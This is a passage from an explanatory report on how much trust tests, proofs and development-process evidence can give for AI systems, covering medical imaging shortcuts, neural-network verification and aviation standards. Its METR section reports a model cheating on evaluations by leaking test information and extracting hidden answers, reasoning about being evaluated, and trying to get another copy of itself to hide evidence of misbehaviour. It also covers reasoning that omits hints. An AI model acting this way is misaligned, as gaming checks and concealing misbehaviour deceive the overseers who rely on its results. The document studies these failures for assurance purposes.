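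Training a model for a single hospital may not avoid the problem. A second network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images. Their pneumonia model could have used this difference, though they didn't establish that it did.

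The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the results for Indiana are imprecise. Performance dropped significantly in only three of the study's five comparisons between hospitals.

#### When a test at another hospital isn't enough

The COVID-19 pandemic led to something close to the worst version of the scanner example. Many developers took all their X-rays of infected patients from one source and all their other X-rays from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 images of infected patients, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images from NIH. The resulting models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

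To find out what the models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that label left and right between X-rays. Inserting a marker in the style common in the COVID-19 images made a COVID-19 result more likely. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The markers therefore influenced the answers, although they have nothing to do with the disease.

Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning appeared in both of their collections, so this cue could help a model even in its external test. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

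According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts are a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found few clinically usable imaging models.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

In Zech and colleagues' data, relying on the hospital improved the score, so training favoured it. In other cases a good rule and a bad one score equally well on the data, and chance decides which one training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test cases like the training data.

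They illustrate this with the start of an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and remains infectious for an average of D days. Early on, the number of infected people therefore grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D.

If β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The early case numbers can't distinguish between the two. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

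1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

This is about 30% for the first pair of values, where R is 3, and 4.5% for the second, where R is 1.4. A computer that fits the model to early data may return either pair, depending on the values it starts from. A health authority could then plan for far too few hospital beds, even though the model fitted all the data so far.

The same thing happens with neural networks, whose training starts from random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in those random values. On ordinary test images they were all about 75.9% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting how it would compare with the others on pixelated ones.

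D'Amour and colleagues used medical systems in several of their experiments. In one, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random values at the start of the last stage of training. The models' results varied more on images from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, but the researchers found that the small number was unlikely to explain the difference.

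Another experiment used 15 models for predicting acute kidney injury, trained on hospital records from a collection covering 703,782 patients. All 15 scored similarly on the standard test. When D'Amour and colleagues changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models' performance fell by different amounts. In two models that differed only in their random starting values, these changes to the data mostly reversed different decisions.

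A stress test like this is evidence about one trained model, not about the method that produced it. If a hospital retrains its kidney model on the same data, the new version may rely on different cues, so the hospital has to test it again. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another, since D'Amour and colleagues often found little correlation between models' results on different tests.

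Underspecification can be easier to correct than a shortcut that improves the score. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test, so developers could remove that cue without losing accuracy once someone had identified it.

### Do current models look at the image?

Recent AI models can answer questions about medical images in ordinary language. They are much more capable than the networks that Zech and DeGrave studied, but their correct answers can still come from something other than the image.

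*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tests models on 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying picture. With the picture, GPT-5 got 66.3% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4%. Without it, models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. They may have remembered the questions from their training data, or used patterns such as which diagnoses are common.

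*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that, for every combination of model and question set it tested, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. A model might, for example, score 50% without images and 80% with them. A small language model trained only on the text of questions and answers also outperformed radiologists and the leading AI models on a set of chest X-ray questions. It never received any X-rays, so its higher score can't mean that it was better at interpreting them.

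The questions are part of the problem. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of medical image questions and found that the wording of the answers, text in the image or signs of the equipment used could all support a correct answer. They repaired questions by removing such cues without changing the medical problem or the correct answer. They caution that their results don't mean models never use the images.

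A hospital can't tell from a score of 80% how well a model would do on new patients whose cases lack those cues. Removing the image is a simple first test. However, *MIRAGE* found that models usually scored lower when they were told the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was removed without telling them, so a test that tells them can underestimate how much they rely on the text.

### Training a system to pass the check

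A check becomes weaker evidence once developers train a system to pass it. Training makes the system better at whatever gets outputs accepted, which includes exploiting anything the check misses.

Suppose power schedules can be faulty in 20 equally common ways, and a checker detects 19 of them. A system produces 1,000 schedules, 100 of them faulty. The checker catches about 95 of these and lets about 5 through. The developers then train the system on the checker's verdicts until every schedule passes. If the new system produces 20 faulty schedules in 1,000, all with the fault the checker misses, it makes a fifth as many mistakes as before, but the operators receive 20 faulty schedules instead of about 5.

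Repeated attempts can do something similar without any training. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct solution and a 1% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the check. A system that makes up to 400 attempts has about a 99% chance of getting an output accepted, and the first accepted output has a 91% chance of being wrong.

A test in June 2026 showed how much the treatment of such outputs can matter. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information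 about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, because any cheating it missed would have counted as success.

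GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR didn't trace this to how OpenAI trained the model, and thinks prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often models cheat. Whatever the cause, the automatic scores alone weren't enough to tell whether a model could do 11-hour tasks or 270-hour tasks.

METR also observed the model reasoning about how it was being evaluated. A system that can recognise a test could behave differently during it, so even many test cases might not show how it behaves in real use.

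### Can the system explain its answer?

Asking a system for its reasons may not reveal how it reached a decision. If the X-ray model's explanation for reporting pneumonia is a cloudy patch in the left lung, a doctor can look for the patch, but finding it doesn't show that it led to the answer. The model may have relied on signs of which scanner was used and then produced a plausible explanation.

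In *MIRAGE*, leading models confidently described details of images that nobody had given them, including number plates and expiry dates. A convincing description of an X-ray therefore doesn't show that the model used the X-ray.

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by changing something that might affect its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the models switched to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

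Testers could examine the X-ray model in the same way. They could cover the cloudy patch and see whether the model still reports pneumonia, or swap the scanner's marks as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) proposes a related test, which pairs each medical image with a correct caption and one containing a single wrong medical term. A model that understands the image should identify the correct caption. Such tests are more informative than asking the model for reasons, but each checks only the cues the tester thought of. An X-ray with a covered patch may also be unlike any image in the model's training data.

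A system's written reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour. It becomes less useful if developers train the system to produce reasoning that looks good, because this also rewards it for leaving the misbehaviour out. METR is therefore reassured that OpenAI avoids training its models against their written reasoning. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether they had would require deep access to the company's internal systems, not just tests of the finished model.

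### Does the design matter if every output passes?

An engineer might reply that none of this matters if a good enough checker examines every decision before anyone acts on it. The argument is short:

1. The checker accepts a decision only if it meets the specification.
2. Every decision that meets the specification also meets the requirement.
3. Nobody acts on a decision until the checker has accepted it.

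Therefore, every decision anyone acts on meets the requirement. No step in this argument depends on the system's design, so the conclusion holds even if the system guesses at random or somebody built it to cause harm. The checker also does not need to have seen similar cases before, because it examines each new decision when the system makes it. A certificate can therefore be useful even if it has nothing to do with how the system found its answer.

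The reply is correct when all three statements are true. They can all be true for some problems, such as dividing chemicals between two storage rooms, provided that the list of dangerous pairs is complete. The warehouse can then safely use a program with a faulty design, as long as it has somewhere safe to keep the chemicals when the checker rejects an answer. A poor design may still be inconvenient, because the checker will reject more of the program's answers.

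Each statement can also fail:

- The first fails if the checker has a bug, receives false data or can be manipulated by the output it is checking. GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions, for example, contained code that revealed information about the tests.
- The second fails if the specification leaves something out, such as the capacity of a power line. For a sepsis dose, no specification that a program can check covers the whole requirement.
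- The third fails if the system can affect the world in ways that bypass the checker. An AI agent might submit a harmless schedule for checking but also change the settings of a power station.

If the second statement is only partly true, it again matters which system produced an output. In the example with 20 kinds of fault, the checker let through 5 faulty schedules from the original system and 20 from the one trained to pass the checker. To estimate how likely a passing schedule was to be faulty, an operator would need to know which system had produced it.

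Bloomfield and Rushby aim to put as little trust as possible in AI components by relying on guards and backups like those described earlier. A checker can do much the same for a power schedule, but no program can confirm from an X-ray alone that a patient has pneumonia. If one could, the hospital would probably use it instead of the X-ray model. The hospital therefore needs to know whether the model relies on the lungs or the scanner before it can trust the next diagnosis.

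## What can be proved about a trained model itself?

A mathematical proof can show that a trained model has a specific property for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tested. Many rules, good and bad, can fit the same record of correct answers. A proof is based on the trained weights rather than that record, so it applies to the rule the model actually follows.

Let N be a network, X a set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. The task is to prove that

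N(*x*) ∈ Y for every *x* ∈ X,

or to find a counterexample, which is an input in X with an output outside Y. Researchers call this neural-network verification, and they call a program that does it a verifier.

### A network with two neurons

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0.

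Suppose a network has two neurons and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between 0 and 1. Its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

An engineer wants to know whether *y* can ever be negative. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) give 1 and (1, 0) give 0, but infinitely many others remain untested.

The simplest method of proof, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn:

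1. *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first neuron's output does too.
2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. *y* is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that *y* is never negative. An output of −1 would require the first neuron to give 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and the second to give 1, which happens only when *x*₁ is 1. The method misses this conflict because it bounds each neuron separately.

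Better methods bound each neuron with a linear formula in the inputs. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. The first neuron's sum is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and

*y* ≥ *x*₁ + *x*₂ − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = *x*₁/2 + 3*x*₂/2 − 1/2.

The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.5. This is closer to the truth than −1 but still not a proof.

Splitting the problem into two cases settles it. If *x*₁ is less than *x*₂, the second neuron gives 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which can't be negative. Otherwise the second neuron gives *x*₁ − *x*₂, so

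*y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂,

which can't be negative either. The second case also needs the linear formulas. With plain intervals the bound would still be −1, because they don't let *x*₁ cancel out.

This combination is called branch-and-bound. The verifier calculates bounds, stops if they prove the property, and otherwise splits the problem and tries again on each part. It can split on whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative, as here, or divide the range of an input.

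Proving a property of a network is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. A network with 300 ReLU neurons could need 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may be extremely long.

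Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, first treats the network as a system of linear equations and lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then corrects them one by one, and splits the problem into a neuron's active and inactive cases only after correcting that neuron five times. In their tests, it often needed to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

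### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test case for these methods is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table using less than 3 megabytes in total.

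Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs.

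Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proof for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proof for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network always advises a turn | Proof for all 42 networks tested |
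| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proof for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the one network tested |

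The last counterexample confirmed a difference from the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The second property was specified more strictly than the requirement. Its 35 counterexamples were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which means that no small change to an input changes the advisory. For one of five chosen inputs, they proved that changing each number by up to 0.025 never changes the advisory, and found a change of at most 0.05 that does. Robustness shows only that the advisory is stable near that input, and the network could still give the same wrong advisory for every input there.

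### From one advisory to a whole encounter

None of these properties rules out a collision. Suppose an intruder is approaching head-on and a network advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn a second later, and keeps alternating. Every advisory satisfies the property that the network advises a turn. But a strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, so the aircraft never points more than 3 degrees away from its original course and may fly into the intruder.

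A proof that the aircraft stay apart must describe how they move and cover the whole sequence of advisories. In Jackson's lift example's terms, the network property is a specification, and it implies the requirement that the aircraft stay apart only when combined with true assumptions about the world.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

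The method first modifies the system to round positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. This limits the number of different inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one. The method then works backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to find the situations that could have led to it. If it reaches a situation in which the aircraft are still beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, it has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision.

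The method usually found an encounter that ended in a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without the rounding, and the original networks also let the aircraft collide. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

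Random simulation would have had trouble finding some of these cases. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 0.07 near collisions on average, so a tester who ran that many would have about a 93% chance of seeing none. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of one in 500,000 for the failure rate. That limit would be correct for encounters drawn in the same way, but the tester would still have missed the fault.

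Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. With the protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the method checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no route to a collision. That proof covers the version with rounding, not the original networks. The method also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could pass within 500 feet of each other between checks. According to Bak and Tran, existing techniques could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

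### What current verifiers can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which ranked 13 verifiers on 3,618 problems, grouped into sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A set normally has six hours in total, so the 186 ACAS Xu problems get about two minutes each. In 2017, by comparison, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property in the table above.

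The verifier α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), notes that the best verifiers have converged on linear bounds with branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors. In the main part of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. These totals don't indicate how often verification succeeds in practice, because the people who propose the problems often remove the easy ones.

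The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, far fewer than a current large language model, and classifies photographs made up of about 150,000 numbers. Some of its problems let only a single pixel change, so a proof about a large network may cover only a small set of possible inputs. The vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as current language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and their problems let each colour value change by at most one step out of 255.

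In one set of problems from power grids, neural networks propose how much each generator should produce, and the verifier must show that no small change in demand leads to a serious violation of the limits on generators, lines and voltages. Such a proof answers a version of the first section's question about whether any forecast could lead to a schedule that breaks a constraint. However, each proof covers only demand close to one known case, and an operator would need proofs that together covered every plausible day.

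### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. With the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting before adding gives 1. A network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines that add the same numbers in a different order.

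Rounding errors affect both proofs and counterexamples. Reluplex limits its own rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't guarantee sound results. In the 2025 neural network verification competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but satisfied it on another.

The organisers tried accepting counterexamples that missed by less than a millionth, but this changes the property being checked. In the two-neuron network, the inputs (0, 0) give an output of exactly 0. If outputs below 0.000001 counted as negative, these inputs would be a counterexample to a true property. Under the 2026 rules, therefore, only a counterexample that holds without this allowance can show that another verifier's proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues run each counterexample with fixed software to make the results reproducible, but they acknowledge that borderline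 cases may still depend on the machine.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Under the strict rule in 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect or unsupported results from SobolBox, five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA. SobolBox searches sample points, and its developer says that its claims of safety are not sound. The other two are designed to produce real proofs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, so a verifier that is wrong more than once in 16 answers loses points overall.

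A wrong proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some problems whose answers they already know, such as a set in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. It would be better if verifiers produced proofs that a small independent program could check, like the certificates for power schedules. The organisers describe this as a long-term goal. It may become more urgent as AI systems write the verifiers. Wehbe and Bak used an AI coding agent to make vibecheck in two months, and it came second in 2026.

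### No formula for a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu properties can be written because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera supplies only the brightness and colour of each pixel. "If there is a pedestrian in the picture, the network reports one" is a clear requirement, but nobody knows a formula for deciding which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, and such a formula could replace the network.

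Researchers usually replace the requirement with local robustness. They take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers. If each can rise or fall by one step or stay the same, the proof covers 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

The proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. It doesn't cover the same pedestrian a step further to the left, in a different coat or in the rain. It also depends on the original label. If a person labelled a statue as a pedestrian, the verifier would prove that the network reliably makes the same mistake.

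Some of the competition's problems describe changes to the scene instead of to pixels. In one set, the camera moves, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second neural network draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that the estimated distance matches. Five numbers control each scene, so the property is easy to state. The proof applies only to pictures that the second network can draw, and nobody has proved that these resemble real camera images.

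Verification is therefore most useful for the part of a system that decides how to act on distances and speeds.

### Do impossibility theorems rule out verification?

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 appears to make verification impossible. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

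No algorithm can tell for every program whether it is safe. Suppose a program runs a calculation and recommends a fatal dose only if the calculation ends. To tell whether the program is safe, an algorithm would have to tell whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every calculation.

Rice's theorem leaves three kinds of verification possible. An engineer can prove a property of one particular program. A verifier can return "don't know" in some cases, as long as every proof it reports is correct. A verifier can also always give an answer if it handles only a restricted class of programs. ReLU networks of fixed size are such a class, because each network has a finite number of cases and linear methods can settle every one, although checking them all can take too long. The theorem matters more for AI agents that write and run their own programs,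 since those could be any programs.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a different limit, based on the amount of information in a single decision. The Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for a million random digits. Here *x* records an input, the AI system's output and the policy the system must follow, and P(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy.

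Hasan's theorem concerns any fixed formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. For every large enough *n*, the system can't prove any statement of the form

P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*.

Suppose the system could prove that K(*x*) > *n* for some *x* and a large *n*. A short program could then search through the proofs until it found such a statement and print its *x*. That program needs only fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* symbols to write. So *x* would have a description much shorter than *n*, which contradicts K(*x*) > *n*.

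This argument is sound and closely follows a 1974 result by Gregory Chaitin. But it doesn't support Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. The theorem shows that the system can't prove that *x* is both compliant and complex, but a user needs to know only that *x* is compliant.

A very complex case can still be easy to certify. Suppose a string complies if its first symbol is 1. Half of all strings of any length comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. Many of these strings are extremely complex, yet anyone can certify each one by reading its first symbol. Similarly, irregular sensor data may make the record of a braking decision very complex, but checking that the command leaves the required distance to the obstacle still takes only a short calculation.

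The conclusion does hold for some policies, such as "the program that the AI system has written never stops running". No fixed formal system can prove every true statement of that kind. This limit has the same cause as Rice's theorem and does not depend on the complexity of the record.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each decision. This is good advice where possible, but it doesn't avoid the supposed limit, because the paper defines a certifiable decision as one for which a proof exists. Any decision that comes with a valid proof was therefore already certifiable.

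### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend proofs from networks to their effects on the world in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

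A guarantee can be a bound on a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that developers should have to supply such guarantees once a system is risky or capable enough.

The collision-avoidance study is a small example. Its world model is the equations of flight, its specification is the 500-foot separation, and its verifier is the backward search. Even there, the proof covered only part of the operating range, and the world model left out wind, sensor errors and intruding aircraft that turn.

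Critics object that proving something about a world model doesn't prove it about the real world. Suppose a developer proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, but the model has a 1% chance of omitting something important, which would raise the chance of harm to 1%. The overall chance of harm is then about one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), a hundred times the proved limit.

Supporters reply that a world model can be deliberately cautious. For example, it can allow for every turn an intruding aircraft might make rather than predict which one it will make. A monitor can also check for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a fallback. But a cautious model may allow so much that no system can be proved safe under it. Bak and Tran point out that no collision-avoidance system can be safe against a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. Engineers have to exclude that possibility,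 and whether they are right to do so depends on how aircraft actually behave.

A second objection is that verifiers can't handle large AI models. The usual answer is that a large model could write a small controller or a power schedule and supply a certificate with it, so verifiers don't have to handle the large model itself. This answer is convincing for tasks with a narrow output, but it doesn't help much with a general assistant that answers questions in ordinary language.

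The specification is the hardest part to defend. Power engineers already have usable equations for the grid and a list of limits it must stay within, so the proposal could work there. No checkable specification captures everything sepsis treatment requires, so a proof could cover little more than the hospital's dose limits.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. This is easy for the two-neuron network, where working through the two cases shows that the output equals *x*₂ plus the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂. Because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both at least 0, this exact explanation also proves that the output can't be negative.

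Explanations of larger networks are only partial. Researchers might find a group of neurons in the X-ray model that respond to images from portable scanners, switch them off and see the diagnoses change. That would be good evidence that the model's diagnoses depend on the type of scanner, and the hospital could act on it. But if they found no such neurons, the diagnoses might still depend on the scanner type, because the information could be spread across many neurons that each do several things.

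An explanation can also be right for most inputs but not all. Suppose researchers write a simple rule that they think describes the X-ray model, and the rule agrees with the model on 9,900 of 10,000 test images. The 100 disagreements may include the patients for whom the model is dangerous, and the 9,900 agreements don't prove that the two will agree on other images. To turn the explanation into a proof, the researchers would have to bound how far the model can depart from the rule on every possible image, which is itself a verification problem for the full network.

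## What can evidence about the development process add?

Evidence about how people built a system can expose mistakes that tests and proofs miss, but it doesn't show how often the system will fail. This evidence is also weaker for a trained model than for conventional software, because the usual methods assume that a person designed every part of the program and can explain its purpose.

### From a requirement to a line of code

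Makers of airliner software follow guidance called DO-178C. The worst effect a failure could have determines the software's assurance level, which sets how much work they must do. Level A has 71 objectives, and Level D has 26.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate of that effect | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 1 in a billion flight hours | Every condition in every decision |
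| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as injuries or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Every line of code |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | No limit | No set amount of the code |

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. An engineer breaks this requirement into three conditions: the altitude is below 500 feet, the aircraft is descending, and the gear isn't locked down. A programmer then writes a line of code that sounds the warning when all three hold.

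At Level A, the testers have to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough here. In one, all three conditions hold and the warning sounds. In each of the others, a different condition is false and the warning stays silent. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, the testers might need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The developers also keep records that link each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. If the programmer had added a condition that silences the warning when the flaps are up, a reviewer tracing the code back would find no requirement for it. A tester working only from the requirement might never have tried the warning with the flaps up.

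A trained model breaks these links. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that the machine develops the model's detailed design, and engineers can't trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs.

Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help much either. The program that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop that multiplies numbers, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero. Testers can run every line with a few images and learn almost nothing about the model, because its behaviour comes from the weights, and no requirement specifies the right value for any individual weight.

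### Intent, correctness and innocuity

DO-178C's objectives describe activities, and people have long argued about which activities are necessary. A group led by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore tried to state what all the activities are for. Michael Holloway of NASA explains the result, three "Overarching Properties", in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019):

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures the behaviour people want.
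- **Correctness:** the implementation behaves as defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Intent is close to what earlier sections called fidelity, and verification tries to show correctness. Innocuity covers things like the extra condition about the flaps. All three raise problems for the model that looks for pneumonia on X-rays.

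Nobody can define pneumonia in terms of pixels, so developers rely heavily on labelled examples to define the intended behaviour. Any mistake in the labels then becomes part of the definition. For its sepsis alarm, for example, Epic's developers identified sepsis largely from billing codes, and a model trained that way learns to predict what a hospital will bill for. Examples also leave cases out. If none of the X-rays show children, the developers have not defined what the model should do with a child's X-ray.

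Engineers can check by ordinary means that a hospital's computer reproduces a trained model's calculations. It is harder to check that the model behaves as its developers intended, because they can only measure this statistically, and they usually know before release that it doesn't always do so. They can't trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code and correct it, as they could in conventional software, and retraining the model to get one image right may make it wrong about another. The SAE International and EUROCAE committee responds by treating safety in machine learning as performance within agreed limits, so a "correct" model is one that makes few enough mistakes.

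Innocuity is probably the worst affected property. It should exclude behaviour nobody asked for, such as a model's reliance on the type of scanner. The reviewer of the landing-gear code could spot the extra condition because every other condition had a requirement behind it. In a network with a million weights, no weight has a requirement behind it, so none stands out as extra.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that preventing design faults, the main strategy for critical software, can't play the same role for AI components. They contrast their own reliance on guards with an approach that claims assurance for the AI itself based on careful training and testing. Regulators have mostly tried to make this second approach workable.

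### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency's early reasoning that, because the behaviour comes from examples, assurance has to shift to the examples and the learning. The agency saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample will perform adequately on data outside that sample.

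One of the cases in EASA's 2024 concept paper is a system that guides a landing from camera images. Suppose a developer wants approval for a similar system.

**Requirements on data.** The developer first states the operating domain. If it includes four kinds of light, six kinds of weather, five runway surfaces and ten distances, there are 4 × 6 × 5 × 10 = 1,200 combinations. A collection of 120,000 images would average 100 for each, but if the test pilots mostly flew on clear days, there may be none of a snowy runway at dusk. Counting the images for each combination would reveal this gap, which an overall accuracy figure would hide. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says developers will also need to trace where their data came from, control its quality, and keep the training and test data independent.

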